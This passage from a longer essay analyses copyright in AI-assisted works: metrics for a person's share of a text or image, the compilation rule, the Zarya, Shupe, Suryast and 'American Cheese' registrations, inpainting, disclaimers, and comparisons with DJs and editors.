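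The total number of bits also doesn't determine how good the result is. In *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Picbreeder with AI models in place of the users, and also ran a version with random choices. The random choices supplied at least as many bits as the users' choices did. But on a measure of how varied the pictures' subjects were, the human archive scored 0.730, compared with 0.692 for the random one and 0.696 for the AI models' at their default settings. These gaps look small, but Earle and colleagues also found the human pictures sharper and more evocative.

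Selection may add less when a generator's random output already looks presentable. In *Collaborative Interactive Evolution of Art in the Latent Space* (2024), people evolved images in a modern generator by repeated selection. Participants preferred the results to random images in 60 per cent of comparisons, where chance would give 50.

### Measuring the person's share

*Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to calculate what share of a finished text comes from the person. It uses a language model to measure how surprising the text is without the person's prompt and then with it. The score is the fraction of the surprise that the prompt removes. If the surprise is 100 nats without the prompt and 40 with it, the score is 0.6.

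Xie and colleagues tested their score on paper abstracts, news articles, patent abstracts and poems, with 2,000 originals of each. Models wrote new versions from the full text, a summary, a title or (except for poems) only a subject. Scores were highest for versions written from the full text and fell with each shorter input. Human annotators compared 1,500 pairs of texts and agreed with the score 95.93 per cent of the time, but every pair had scores more than 0.1 apart, which left out the hardest cases. In real conversations with ChatGPT, one request to edit a text scored 92.86 per cent and one request for creative writing 16.14 per cent.

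Choosing among outputs has no effect on this score, which depends only on the prompt and the finished text. Someone who generates fifty sonnets and keeps the best gets the same score as someone who got that sonnet on the first try from the same prompt. By the best-of-n formula, counting the choice would add about 2.9 nats, or about 2 per cent of the roughly 140 nats in a sonnet at one nat per token. Xie and colleagues themselves warn that selection, editing and compilation may matter for copyright. *Man, Machine, and Masterpiece* (2026) also leaves selection out of its mock system, which divides an artist's contribution into seven parts, including prompting, sketching and refinement.

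The score is also easy to inflate. Amin and colleagues asked seven models to write news articles from a title and to include eight random codes given in the prompt. The codes added nothing to the news, but they raised the average score by 13 to 27 points, because a code is nearly impossible to guess without the prompt and nearly certain with it. One model's articles averaged 85 per cent human when scored using the full prompt, and 15 per cent when scored using the same prompt without the codes. A prompt pasted from another chatbot also gets full credit, since the record doesn't identify its author.

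*Value Over Language Model* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) scores an article on its facts rather than its wording. A program reduces the article to a list of facts, deletes them step by step, and has a model rewrite the article from those that remain. It stops when the rewritten article is no more surprising than one written from the headline alone, and the score is the share of facts deleted by that point. The median score was 0.7 for 100 human-written news articles and 0.0 for AI-written articles on the same headlines. This may be a sensible way to credit a peer reviewer who finds the flaws in a paper and has a model write them up, but it is a poor guide to copyright, which protects wording but not facts.

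### Amount and kind

Someone who shuts their eyes and points at one of 2,496 images supplies 11.3 bits, as much as the most careful judge could. Pointing at random always supplies the maximum, while a person with predictable taste supplies less. The best-of-n formula handles this case better, because a random pick does not shift the distribution. But it assigns the full value to any consistent rule. Always keeping the image with the largest file size out of four adds 0.92 bits, the same as a painter's choice of the best composition.

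Editing raises a similar problem. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) reviews studies of people correcting machine translations, which have found that a small change can take a lot of judgement and a large one can be mechanical.

Copyright depends much more on the kind of contribution than on its size. Rural's telephone directory had about 7,700 listings, which would contain some 100,000 bits of information even if only the last four digits of each number were unpredictable. The Supreme Court held that copyright protected none of it. A haiku might contain only a hundred bits and still easily qualify for protection.

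The arithmetic supports the Copyright Office's factual point that Allen's choices, even with a long prompt, could not have determined most of the details in his picture. But a photographer's decisions about where to stand, where to point the camera and when to press the button probably amount to a few dozen bits in a file of millions. Courts treat the photographer as the author because those decisions concern angle, light and timing. Requiring a minimum number of bits for authorship would disqualify most photographers along with Allen.

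## Arranging several outputs into one work

Jason Allen tried to register a single picture generated by Midjourney. Someone who arranges sixty such pictures into a comic also chooses their order, lays out the pages and writes the story. American copyright law treats this work as a separate contribution, which can be original even when anyone may copy the individual pictures.

### The compilation rule

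A compilation is a work whose originality lies in how someone selected, coordinated or arranged its parts. Under the Copyright Act's definition, which the Ninth Circuit's *17.16 Compilation (17 U.S.C. § 101)* repeats for jurors in the western states, the test is whether "the resulting work as a whole constitutes an original work of authorship". The parts don't have to be original, and can be bare facts, as in the telephone directory case, or poems whose copyright has expired. Any one of the three acts is enough, so a list of the year's best short stories can be original in its choices even if the titles are in alphabetical order.

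Section 103 of the U.S. Code's copyright title limits the compiler's copyright to what the compiler contributed and gives them no exclusive right in the material they started from. Lawyers call this protection thin because it covers only the selection and arrangement, or a few added elements, and leaves the rest free to copy.

In 1997 a U.S. appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, applied the rule to the *Urantia Book*, a religious text that both sides believed celestial beings had dictated. The court held that such a book can have copyright only if there was "human selection and arrangement of the revelations", a phrase quoted in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023). It found enough of this in the way the recipients had posed their questions and organised the answers. Posing those questions resembles prompting an AI, but the court counted it towards the structure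 of the whole book and did not make anyone the author of a particular answer.

The U.S. Copyright Office (2012) confirmed in a policy statement that it had long accepted copyright claims in the arrangement of parts that nobody could register separately, so the rule was well settled when the Office received the first AI comic.

### Zarya of the Dawn

Kristina Kashtanova wrote the text of *Zarya of the Dawn*, an 18-page comic, and made its pictures with Midjourney. The Copyright Office registered the comic on 15 September 2022, the day Kashtanova applied. The application named Kashtanova as the author and did not mention AI, although the word "Midjourney" was on the cover. The Office then learned from Kashtanova's social media posts how the pictures were made. On 28 October it warned that it would cancel the registration unless Kashtanova could show what a human had authored.

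According to Manatt's *A New Dawn for Copyright?*, Kashtanova's lawyer argued that Midjourney was merely a tool, which would make Kashtanova the author of everything in the comic. As a fallback, the lawyer argued that the comic was a compilation because Kashtanova had selected, coordinated and arranged its text and pictures. In a letter of 21 February 2023, the Copyright Office rejected the first argument and accepted the second.

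Kashtanova kept the copyright in the text, having written all of it without AI, and in the selection, coordination and arrangement of the text and images. The Office relied on a statement that Kashtanova had "selected, refined, cropped, positioned, framed, and arranged" the images. It found that Kashtanova had made creative choices in selecting images for the comic and in placing the images and words on each page. Kashtanova lost any claim to the Midjourney images themselves. The Fashion Law's *A Running List of U.S. Copyright Decisions on AI Works* (2026) reports that the Office cancelled the original certificate and issued a narrower one with the same effective date.

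The Office excluded the images for much the same reasons it later gave against Allen. In its view, a prompt works more like a suggestion than an instruction, so a user cannot predict the picture. It contrasted this with Photoshop, where an artist decides what to change and controls each step. The Office therefore concluded that Midjourney users are not the "master mind" behind their images, a phrase from the Supreme Court's opinion in the Sarony case. Kashtanova had entered hundreds or thousands of prompts to get as close as possible to the picture they had in mind, but this did not change the Office's conclusion. The Office also found that Kashtanova's retouching of Zarya's lips in one image was too slight to count.

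Authors Alliance's *Copyright Office Issues Opinion Letter on Copyright in AI-Generated Images* (2023) compares Kashtanova's claim with that of David Slater, a photographer who said he owned a selfie that a macaque took with his camera. By the Office's reasoning, Slater could not own the selfie but could own the arrangement of an album of macaque selfies. The comparison is slightly unfair to Kashtanova, who requested each picture to fit a particular place in a story. The Office gave no separate credit for that planning, though some of it presumably shows in the arrangement.

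*(Hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026) notes that the U.S. Copyright Office's 2025 report describes arrangement as a way to protect "the output as a whole". This phrase refers to the combination, not everything in it. Registration applications now have to include a disclaimer, a statement that excludes material the applicant did not author. By January 2026 the Office had registered thousands of works made using AI, up from the hundreds it reported a year earlier.

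### AI Machinations and AI Suro's Wife

Elisa Shupe, a US Army veteran, used ChatGPT extensively to write *AI Machinations: Tangled Webs and Typed Words*, a novel that draws on her life. Knibbs (2024), in *Author Granted Copyright Over Book With AI-Generated Text*, describes her attempt to get copyright in the text itself. She applied on 10 October 2023, asking for an exemption under disability law because cognitive impairments made writing difficult. The Copyright Office refused a week later. Her lawyers appealed in January 2024. They compared ChatGPT to a prosthetic leg and argued, as an alternative, that she had compiled the book by selecting and organising pieces of generated text.

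In April 2024 the Office accepted the alternative and did not address the disability argument. The registration covers only how Shupe selected, coordinated and arranged the generated text, and it takes effect from the date of her first application. Hogan Lovells' *Windows into the future* describes this as an extension of the approach in *Zarya* and predicts litigation over how much such registrations protect.

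The result is odd because Shupe had done much more than arrange the output. In her appeal, she set the raw output beside the finished book to show that she had changed almost every line. For example, she changed ChatGPT's "a complex mix of concern and annoyance evident in his gaze" to "his gaze reflecting both worry and irritation". The new words are hers, but the registration does not mention them. The Office may have thought such substitutions too minor, or it may have granted the narrower claim that her lawyers offered. Shupe's registration therefore gives her no right to stop someone from copying individual sentences of her novel, whereas Kashtanova, who wrote every word of the comic, can stop someone from copying its dialogue.

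*AI Suro's Wife*, a South Korean film, had a similar outcome. The company Nara Knowledge Information made it with several AI programs for the script, pictures and sound, and registered it on 29 December 2023. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *South Korea grants copyright to AI generated work, ‘AI Suro’s Wife’ film* (2024) lists what the company said its staff had done. They chose among texts, pictures and voices at each stage and kept the images consistent. They retouched images dozens of times in Photoshop and with inpainting, in which a person marks part of an image and the generator redraws only that part. They also put the images into the video and used their own small language model to help include a Korean song.

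The Korea Copyright Commission did not accept the film as a video work. It recognised the human selection, arrangement and composition of the AI images, but not the images themselves, according to Asia Economy's *Whose AI Movie Is It?*. The English version of the Korean Copyright Act listed under South Korea's Ministry of Culture, Sports and Tourism (2024) calls works of this kind "Compilation Works". English-language reports say the commission registered the film as an "edited work", which could be misread as meaning that the retouching earned the registration. As with Shupe's novel, the applicant described a great deal of editing and got a right in the arrangement.

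### What a copier may take

Suppose an author makes a 20-page comic with three AI images on each page. The author writes all the dialogue and captions, picks the 60 images from several hundred and lays out every page, but doesn't alter any image. Under American law, the author's claim against someone who copies from the comic depends on what that person takes.

| What the copier takes | Can the author object? | Why |
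|---|---|---|
| One image, printed on a T-shirt | No | The image has no human author, and the copier leaves behind its place among the others. |
| A page layout, filled with different images and words | Almost certainly not | A grid of panels is a format, which anyone may use. |
| A page with the same images in the same places, but no words | Perhaps | The copier takes the author's choices, but three images may be too few to be original on their own. |
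| The dialogue and captions | Yes | The author wrote them and has ordinary copyright in them. |
| The whole book | Yes | The copier takes both the text and the arrangement. |

The text gives the author by far the strongest protection. If ChatGPT had written it, as it did in Shupe's case, anyone could copy any speech from the comic, and the author could claim only the arrangement.

The case is harder when a copier keeps all sixty images, shuffles them and writes a new story around them. Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, told Knibbs that Shupe's copyright would not stop someone from rearranging her paragraphs into a different story. He is probably right if the copier takes only some of the paragraphs. But a registration like hers covers selection as well as arrangement, and someone who reuses every picture or paragraph in a new order still takes the whole selection. The comic's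 author would therefore have an argument against the copier, who could weaken it by leaving out twenty images and adding some new ones.

The copier could also ask a generator for sixty similar pictures. Judge Kenneth Lee's opinion in *Rodney Woodland v. Montero Hill*, a 2025 Ninth Circuit case, shows how little a thin copyright protects against imitation. Rodney Woodland claimed that the musician Lil Nas X had posted photographs of himself that were too similar to Woodland's. The court held that copyright protected only the selection and arrangement of elements in each photograph, and that these were not similar enough. It dismissed the claim for that reason and because Woodland had not plausibly alleged that the musician had access to his photographs. The comic's author has no copyright in the individual pictures, so imitating them one at a time would be safer still.

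Winning against someone who copies the whole book may not bring in much money either. American law lets some copyright owners claim a fixed sum instead of proving their losses, ordinarily between $750 and $30,000 for each work infringed, and it counts a compilation as one work. The Ninth Circuit's *VHT, Inc. v. Zillow Group, Inc.* (2023) concerned 2,700 photographs from a database that the photography company VHT had registered as a compilation. The court allowed an award for each photograph because VHT had also registered the images individually and licensed them separately or by property, giving them economic value of their own. Nobody can register the comic's sixty images separately, so its author would get one award for the book.

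### How little is too little

An arrangement has to meet the same minimum of creativity as any other work. Alphabetical order failed to meet it in the telephone directory case, and Samuelson (2016) lists other compilations that courts have refused to protect, including ones that were derived mechanically, were dictated by function, or merely follow a system. A calendar of twelve lighthouse pictures in the order the generator made them would count as mechanically derived. Putting the snowy lighthouse in January is a choice, but probably too obvious a one to add any creativity.

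The calendar could still qualify through its selection, if its maker chose the twelve pictures from a hundred for how they look together. The owner of the hourly poems has a weaker case, because the order is chronological and any originality has to come from the deletions. A rule such as deleting every poem with a swear word is as mechanical as alphabetical order. Deleting poems for being sentimental would take more judgement.

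The number of parts matters too. In *Satava v. Lowry* (2003), a maker of glass jellyfish sculptures claimed copyright in a combination of common features such as bright colours, a vertical pose and a clear glass casing. The Ninth Circuit held that a combination of unprotected elements is an original work only if the elements are numerous enough and their arrangement original enough. Half a dozen stock features did not meet that standard. The Copyright Office generally refuses to register compilations of only two or three elements because there is so little to choose or arrange. A triptych of AI images would therefore probably be refused, while sixty images over twenty pages would probably be accepted. There is no fixed cutoff between the two, and Writer Beware's *Generative AI and Copyrightability* (2025) doubts that the Office can keep deciding such claims one by one in the long run.

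South Korea seems to set a fairly low minimum for compilations. It registered 8,389 of them in 2024, 48 per cent more than the year before, but Asia Economy's *Copyright Registrations Decline for the First Time Ever* attributes most of the increase to product images for online shops and very little to AI.

The arrangement also has to be a person's own. The Office accepted Kashtanova's claim on the understanding that Kashtanova had done all the selecting and arranging. Someone who asks a generator for a finished comic page has left the layout to the machine as well as the drawing. Someone who asks a model to pick the best twenty of a thousand images and put them in order has likewise left the selection and arrangement to the model. As generators do more of the selecting and arranging, fewer people will be able to claim an arrangement as their own.

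### One picture and sixty

A person can get a copyright for an afternoon spent arranging sixty pictures, but Allen didn't get one for 114 hours spent on a single picture. The difference may seem arbitrary. The amount of information in the choices doesn't explain it, because shuffling the pictures at random would supply at least as much information as arranging them with care.

Section 103 gives a better explanation because it separates the compiler's contribution from the material the compiler started with. Kashtanova's dialogue and page design would remain if someone replaced all sixty images in the comic, whereas only Allen's retouching would remain if someone removed Midjourney's image from his work. The U.S. Copyright Office wrote in its 2025 report, quoted in The Illusion of More's *USCO Issues 2nd Report on Artificial Intelligence*, that a finished output reflects the user's "acceptance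 of the AI system's interpretation". Kashtanova accepted Midjourney's pictures in the same way, but then arranged them into a comic.

Under the rule, credit goes to whoever did the arranging, so a single picture would also qualify if the user had placed its elements one by one. Samuelson observes that every human creation is at some level a compilation, and that even a garden can count as a compilation of plants. Edward Lee's giraffe picture could then be a compilation of a giraffe, a man and a bench, but Midjourney, not the user, positioned the bench.

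Kashtanova's position is also close to Allen's. She has no copyright in any single picture in *Zarya*, just as he has none in his, so anyone may copy one. The Copyright Office registered a single AI image as a selection and arrangement in January 2025, but Ladhani (2026), in *Assessing Human Authorship in AI-Generated Works*, explains that its maker had gone on to erase and adjust parts of the picture by hand.

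## Editing an output, and starting from one's own material

In January 2025, the Copyright Office registered a single AI image, "A Single Piece of American Cheese", as a selection and arrangement. Kent Keirsey, the chief executive of the software company Invoke, made it with the company's program. He chose a starting picture and then worked almost entirely by inpainting.

### Redrawing one region

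Inpainting changes part of a finished image. The person paints over the area they want to change, and the program stores it as a mask. They then type a prompt for the area, such as "dark storm cloud", and set how strongly the program should alter it. The program adds random noise inside the mask and removes it in steps, much as it does when generating a whole image.

At full strength, the area starts as pure static and the old content disappears. At low strength, the program adds only a little noise, so the old shapes survive and mostly their texture changes. In a common version of the method, the program restores the original picture outside the mask after every step, adding enough noise to match the area being edited. The network then uses the surroundings in its next estimate, so a new cloud usually joins up with the clouds around it.

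The person decides where the change goes, how large it is and roughly what it should show, and can run the same edit several times and keep the best result. The model generates the details of the new area. For example, someone who masks the stray second lamp in the lighthouse picture and asks for sky will remove the lamp, but the model will generate the clouds that replace it.

### A Single Piece of American Cheese

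Keirsey's first prompt asked for fractured glass with faces in the facets, glazed brushstrokes and "spaghetti noodle hair". According to Patry Copyright Blog's *Cheese and AI*, he then generated three images, put one of them on a digital canvas, enlarged it, and inpainted it more than 35 times in ten minutes. These edits added a third eye, an upper body, internal organs and the melting cheese of the title, none of which were in the first prompt.

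The Copyright Office refused to register the image in August 2024, saying it lacked human authorship. Invoke then explained Keirsey's role and sent a time-lapse video of him at work, and the Office registered the image on 30 January 2025. Winshel, in *U.S. Copyright Office Grants Registration to AI-Generated Artwork*, reports that the Office's letter referred to the video, which showed Keirsey selecting parts and revising prompts. The letter also mentioned Invoke's argument that the image was like a collage.

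Invoke (2025) claimed rights in how Keirsey had selected, coordinated and arranged the inpainted pieces, but not in the pieces themselves. Kristina Kashtanova got the same right in the layout of a comic, whereas here it applies to a single image. Anyone may print the slice of cheese alone on a T-shirt, but printing the whole picture copies Keirsey's arrangement.

Invoke, which sells the software, said openly that it was looking for the "floor", the least a person could do and still get a registration. Some readers think the floor it found is very low. In *Cheese and AI*, the copyright scholar William Patry called both the changes and the time spent on them slight. He thinks the Office changed its mind because Invoke could document each creative choice. Invoke's program had saved every accepted edit as a separate layer, along with the settings.

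The ten minutes shouldn't count against Keirsey, because a photographer can earn a copyright in a fraction of a second. Jason Allen's 114 hours using Midjourney likewise didn't count in his favour.

A better objection is that the changes were slight. The generator had already arranged the face, the glass and the brushstrokes in the picture Keirsey started from, so his own arrangement consists only of what he added or moved. Winshel also finds that the final image is not markedly different from the first, and concludes that the threshold is not especially high. If Invoke sues a copier, a judge will have to separate Keirsey's arrangement from the generator's, which the registration did not require anyone to do in detail.

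### Whether a prompt for a region is still a prompt

The ChatGPT Is Eating the World post *AI-generated image received copyright registration based on “selection, coordination, and arrangement”* welcomes the registration but rejects the reasoning behind it. Keirsey, too, typed prompts, though for individual regions of his image. If a prompt like "melting cheese" is only an idea when used to generate a whole picture, the same is true when it is used to generate part of one. The blog would instead apply something like Edward Lee's "bare minimum" test, regardless of the tool used.

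The Office has a good answer, because Invoke's registration covers the placement of the pieces and excludes the pieces that the prompts produced. The Office therefore does not have to treat prompts as expression when they are used inside a mask. Keirsey decided where to put an eye and where to put cheese, and the arrangement of things in a picture is part of its expression, as it was when Sarony arranged the draperies around Oscar Wilde. The Office's 2025 report, which ChatGPT Is Eating the World quotes, describes tools of this kind as letting users control "the selection and placement of individual creative elements".

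Inpainting also preserves earlier decisions, whereas each new prompt Allen wrote could lose what he had liked in the previous set of images. Keirsey's final edit left his earlier ones in place except where it overlapped them, so his choices accumulated in the picture.

This defence is weak because a sentence can fix a position too. "A slice of cheese across the top of the head, and a third eye midway between the brows" leaves the model about as little freedom over placement as a hastily painted mask. If the output matches the sentence, it is hard to see why a user should get copyright for painting the mask but not for writing the sentence. The Office could reply that generators often ignored such sentences, as Midjourney more or less admitted in its manual, but that depends on the software and can change.

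A mask can also leave placement to the model, as when someone marks the entire top half of a picture and asks for "something strange." The number of edits is therefore a poor guide to authorship, since five carefully placed objects could show more of it than 35 vague requests.

### Changes made by hand

When a person retouches an output with a brush or rewrites a generated paragraph, the new part is clearly theirs and not the machine's. American law treats the result as a derivative work, meaning one based on an earlier work, and the person's copyright covers only what they added. The U.S. Copyright Office compares Allen to an engraver who copies an old painting and gains no rights in the painting.

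The addition still has to be more than trivial. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Second Request for Reconsideration for Refusal to Register SURYAST* (2023), a decision about a picture by Ankit Sahni, gives examples of changes that are too small: improving a photograph's colour and tone, removing visual noise, and choosing a single number for the strength of a filter.

By that standard, darkening the sky over the lighthouse probably wouldn't qualify for copyright. Painting out the second lamp is slightly more likely to qualify, but it only replaces a small object with more sky, and the Office found Kashtanova's retouching of a character's lips too slight. Painting in a lighthouse keeper who leans over the rail with his coat blowing would almost certainly qualify, though the copyright would cover only the keeper and not the waves.

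Allen's retouching is hard to place on this scale. He said he had used Photoshop to "beautify and adjust various cosmetic details", which sounds close to the trivial end. But the examiner saw "new creative authorship" in the final picture and offered to consider a limited registration. The Office was more cautious in its final decision and said only that he could apply again and explain why his changes were enough.

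The U.S. Copyright Office describes this offer inconsistently, even within its court brief. It says in one passage that it would have issued a certificate, in another that Allen "likely could have" registered the picture, and in a third that it was willing to consider his contributions, so it is unclear how much he turned down.

A registration limited to Allen's retouching would have had some value, because anyone who copies the whole finished picture also copies the retouching. While Midjourney's original image stayed private, copiers had only the finished picture to work from, but the Office's brief now reproduces the two side by side. The Office also finds the poses, composition and lighting nearly identical in both, so Allen's contribution might be hard to see.

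### What the disclaimer does

The Office wanted Allen to file a disclaimer for the Midjourney image. Applicants must disclaim AI-generated material if it is more than de minimis, or roughly, more than trivial. The person's own contribution must also be more than de minimis. A picture can therefore contain enough human work to register and enough AI-generated material to require a disclaimer.

The form has a space for this, and a phrase such as "background image generated by artificial intelligence" is enough. Applicants do not have to list their tools or estimate percentages. The rule is much older than AI generators. Application forms in use as early as 1909 had a space for the "New Matter in This Version" of a book. Someone who publishes a public-domain novel with a new introduction and illustrations has to disclaim the novel in the same way.

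The U.S. Copyright Office defends the requirement by arguing that a certificate creates a presumption in court that the copyright is valid and that the facts stated in the certificate are true. If Allen had registered his picture without a disclaimer, a copier would have had to prove that he did not author the singers, the stage and the light. An applicant who leaves material out of a disclaimer can also lose the registration. In *Oliver v. Meow Wolf* (2023), a federal court in New Mexico invalidated a registration because the applicant had knowingly failed to exclude someone else's work.

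Most applicants give up nothing by signing a disclaimer, since it excludes only material they could not have owned. But Allen believes he authored the Midjourney image. By signing, he would have conceded the question he wanted a court to decide, so his refusal makes sense even though he might otherwise have obtained a registration.

### Rewriting 300 words out of 1,000

Suppose a model writes a 1,000-word article about a disused lighthouse, and a person rewrites 300 words of it. They replace the opening with 200 words of their own about climbing the stairs with their grandfather. The other 100 are single-word changes scattered through the rest, such as "big" for "large".

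The person has ordinary copyright in the new opening and can object if another website copies it. Anyone can use the 700 words the person left unchanged. The scattered changes probably add very little protection, because swapping one adjective in a fifteen-word sentence does not make the sentence the person's own. Even Elisa Shupe's registration did not cover the sentences she had reworded in her novel. So a rival could reprint nearly everything after the opening without much risk.

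Copyright in the edits does not depend on the percentage of the text changed. The same 200-word opening would have the same protection in a 10,000-word article, where it would make up 2 per cent of the text. Another editor could replace 300 words with synonyms and have no copyright, despite changing the same 30 per cent of the text.

A person who restates one of the model's paragraphs in their own sentences owns those sentences, even though the points and their order came from the model. No one owns the model's draft, so no one can object to a close paraphrase of it, which might have infringed the writer's copyright if a human had written the draft.

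To register the article, the person would claim the text they wrote and disclaim "some text generated by artificial intelligence". The registration would not show which sentences are theirs, so they would have to prove that separately if they sued.

Someone who writes the 1,000 words first and then has a model rewrite 300 of them is in a much better position. The remaining 700 words are the person's from the start, and only the model's replacements need a disclaimer. If the model merely corrects some spelling, there is probably nothing to disclaim. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), using AI to assist human creativity rather than replace it does not affect copyright protection. But what remains of a person's work is harder to identify when a generator has redrawn all of it.

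### A sunset in the style of Van Gogh

Sahni photographed the sun setting behind a building and put the photograph into RAGHAV, an AI painting app. He also gave the app a copy of Vincent van Gogh's *The Starry Night* and a number that set how strongly to apply the painting's style. He did not alter the picture the app produced, which he called "Suryast".

Style transfer of this kind relies on a neural network trained to recognise what is in pictures. According to Sahni's account, RAGHAV's network first learned from 14 million images, then learned from a second collection how to apply one picture's style to another's content. It generates a new image with the content of the photograph and the style of Van Gogh's painting, rather than overlaying the painting on the photograph.

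Sahni applied to register "Suryast" in the United States on 1 December 2021. He named himself and RAGHAV as its authors and gave RAGHAV's year of birth as 2020. The Office asked how he had made the picture, received a 17-page explanation, and refused the application three times on slightly different grounds:

- **June 2022:** the picture lacked human authorship, and whatever Sahni had contributed could not be separated from what the program produced.
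- **April 2023:** the picture was a derivative work based on his photograph, and everything new in it came from RAGHAV.
- **December 2023:** the Office's Review Board found that RAGHAV, not Sahni, controlled where the sunset, clouds and building would go, whether they would appear, and what colours they would have.

Sahni had by then asked to remove RAGHAV as an author. He argued that the app was a tool like Photoshop. He also argued that his photograph was an early stage of "Suryast", like a sketch for a painting, so the Office should consider the two together. The Board answered that the photograph was a separate work because he had fixed it separately, and that he could register it. It also quoted his earlier description of the app's contribution as "distinct, disparate and independent" from his own.

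The Board's conclusion about the brushwork was well supported. Sahni chose a famous painting and a number, and the model, Raghav, determined how each stroke would curve. Sahni himself had told an interviewer that Raghav chose the brush strokes and the colours.

Its finding about placement is much less convincing. Holland & Knight (2023) describe "Suryast" as recognisably a heavily stylised version of the photograph, in which the sun is still the focal point and the building still has its slatted fence. Sahni decided where the sun and the building would appear in the frame when he took the photograph. RAGHAV could perhaps have moved them, but it kept the content of the photograph, as it was designed to do.

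### The suit over Suryast

On 8 May 2026, Sahni's company sued the Copyright Office in federal court in California. In its complaint, quoted in PetaPixel's *Artist Sues Copyright Office Over its Refusal to Register His AI-Enhanced Photo* (2026), the company says that the photograph supplied "the baseline creative elements of the work", including the buildings, the sunset and their relative locations. The Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from May 2026* (2026) reports that Sahni now claims to have authored the image himself.

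The suit alleges that the Office applied a blanket rule against AI and ignored the facts of his case. IP &amp; Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026) notes that a win might only require the Office to review the picture again. There appears to be no ruling yet.

Sahni may have a stronger case than Allen because he began with a photograph that was clearly his own, as IP & Media Law Updates also suggests. It adds that it is unclear what the Office could ask him to disclaim. That seems overstated, since he could disclaim the brushwork and colours and keep the composition. His claim is a problem because it covers the whole picture.

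According to CIPPIC, the legal clinic that brought a Canadian case over the same image, Sahni defends a registration there that names the app, RAGHAV, as co-author, and says the app made its own independent interpretation of his inputs. An American judge may question how this fits with his argument in California that the app works like a photo filter. The Canadian case was still undecided in July 2026, when Music Publishers Canada (2026) filed arguments in it.

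If Sahni loses, he can still register the photograph. Someone who copies "Suryast" also copies whatever survives of the photograph's framing and angle, so Sahni might be able to sue over that. Neither a copyright in the photograph nor one in "Suryast" would let him stop others from painting a different sunset with the same Van Gogh-style swirls.

### A drawing that shows through

Kashtanova, who wrote *Zarya of the Dawn*, had more success with the picture "Rose Enigma". Kashtanova drew a mask-like face with roses by hand, gave the drawing to an image generator, and added a prompt for a photorealistic cyborg woman with flowers coming out of her head. The generator kept the outlines of the drawing and added realistic skin, petals and lighting.

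The Copyright Office registered the picture, but only for the human drawing that a viewer could clearly see in it and separate from the rest. Kashtanova had disclaimed the machine's contribution. The registration therefore covers elements such as the outline of the face and the arrangement of the stems, but not their realistic shading. Someone could borrow the texture of a petal without taking Kashtanova's work, as long as they did not also trace the composition.

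The Office's 2025 report requires human material to be perceptible in the output, which is hard to reconcile with the Office's reasons for refusing to register "Suryast". Sahni's photograph was a finished, separate work before the generator used it, but so was Kashtanova's drawing, so that cannot explain why the Office treated the two cases differently. The extent of the change cannot explain it either, because both generators redrew the whole surface and left the layout recognisable.

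The disclaimer explains more, because Kashtanova asked only for the drawing that showed through, while Sahni asked for everything. Sahni may also have had less to claim. Kashtanova invented every line of the drawing, whereas Sahni did not design the building or the sunset, and copyright in a photograph does not extend to the things it shows. He could claim only the viewpoint and framing in "Suryast", which is less than the buildings, sky and sun listed in his complaint.

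When someone gives a generator a rough sketch, the output's protection extends only to the parts of the sketch that are still perceptible in it, so the more the model improves the sketch, the less of it remains to protect. For example, a child's drawing of a lighthouse might become an elaborate seascape that keeps only the tower's position, and putting a tower in the middle of a page is unlikely to be original on its own.

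### Editing by conversation

With newer models that take requests in plain English, a person can upload a photograph, ask for a different sky, and then ask for the fence to stay as it was. The model identifies which part of the picture the words refer to, so the person doesn't have to paint a mask.

These models make it hard to treat inpainting and prompting as different activities. If the model reliably changes only the fence, a person who types the request has the same control over placement that Keirsey had with his masks, and the Office's reasons for registering his picture would apply. The person has less control than Keirsey did if the model redraws the whole scene and alters a face, however the request was worded. How much each request left to the model therefore matters more than whether the person masked an area or typed a sentence.

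Requests in the same conversation can differ a lot in how much they leave the model to decide. "Make the ending sadder" gives a chatbot an idea, and the chatbot writes the ending. A request for a better composition also leaves the model a lot to decide. "Replace the last sentence with: The lamp went out at four, and nobody relit it" is dictation. The sentence belongs to the person who typed it, and the chatbot has as little to decide as the printer did when he worked for the man with the maps. "Move the lamp to the left edge" falls somewhere in between, since the person sets the position and the model redraws the lamp.

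The material a person started with can also gradually disappear over a long conversation. Someone might upload their own drawing and ask for thirty changes, each of which keeps most of the previous picture. By the end, none of the original lines may be left. They could then claim nothing for the drawing under the perceptibility rule and would have to rely on the thirty requests, many of which the Office would probably call ideas.

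## DJs, editors, directors and other people who choose

People who use AI generators sometimes compare themselves to film directors, DJs and book editors. Directors work largely by asking other people for changes, and audiences still call the films theirs. DJs make sets from other people's records, and book editors cut sentences they did not write. However, the rights and credit that directors, DJs and editors receive differ with the law and customs of each trade.

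### DJs

A club DJ chooses which records to play and in what order. The DJ also mixes them, matching their speeds so the beat continues from one record to the next and turning down the bass of the first as the second comes in. Songwriters, singers and producers made the records. They or their companies own the rights, usually one copyright in the song and another in the recording, so anyone releasing a mix as an album needs permission for every track.

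A DJ's mix can have its own copyright, covering the choice of tracks, their order and the transitions. Kristina Kashtanova got the same kind of right in the layout of a comic. But American law doesn't protect any part of a work that unlawfully uses someone else's copyrighted material, so a continuous mix of unlicensed tracks gets almost no protection. A person who arranges AI images rarely has this problem, because the images usually have no owner unless they copy an existing work.

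The sleeve of a mix album also typically separates the contributions, crediting the DJ with "mixed by" and naming the artist beside each track.

The rights someone gets by choosing tracks without mixing them are less clear. Ministry of Sound, a London dance label, sold compilation albums of tracks it had chosen and ordered but not created. In September 2013 it sued the streaming service Spotify in the High Court for refusing to delete users' playlists that copied the albums (The Drum, *Spotify sued by Ministry of Sound over compilation album/playlist similarities*, 2013). Some users had named their playlists "Ministry of Sound", according to MTLR's *Just a Playlist… or Something More?* (2013). Spotify had licences for the individual tracks. As the law firm William Fry understands it, the label argued that selecting and arranging the tracks made each album an intellectual creation in its own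 right.

Ministry of Sound's claim against Spotify was unusual. A lawyer quoted in TIME's *Spotify Sued by Ministry of Sound for User-Created Playlists* (2013) knew of no other case of anyone trying to claim just the playlist. Labels usually registered the whole album, including its artwork.

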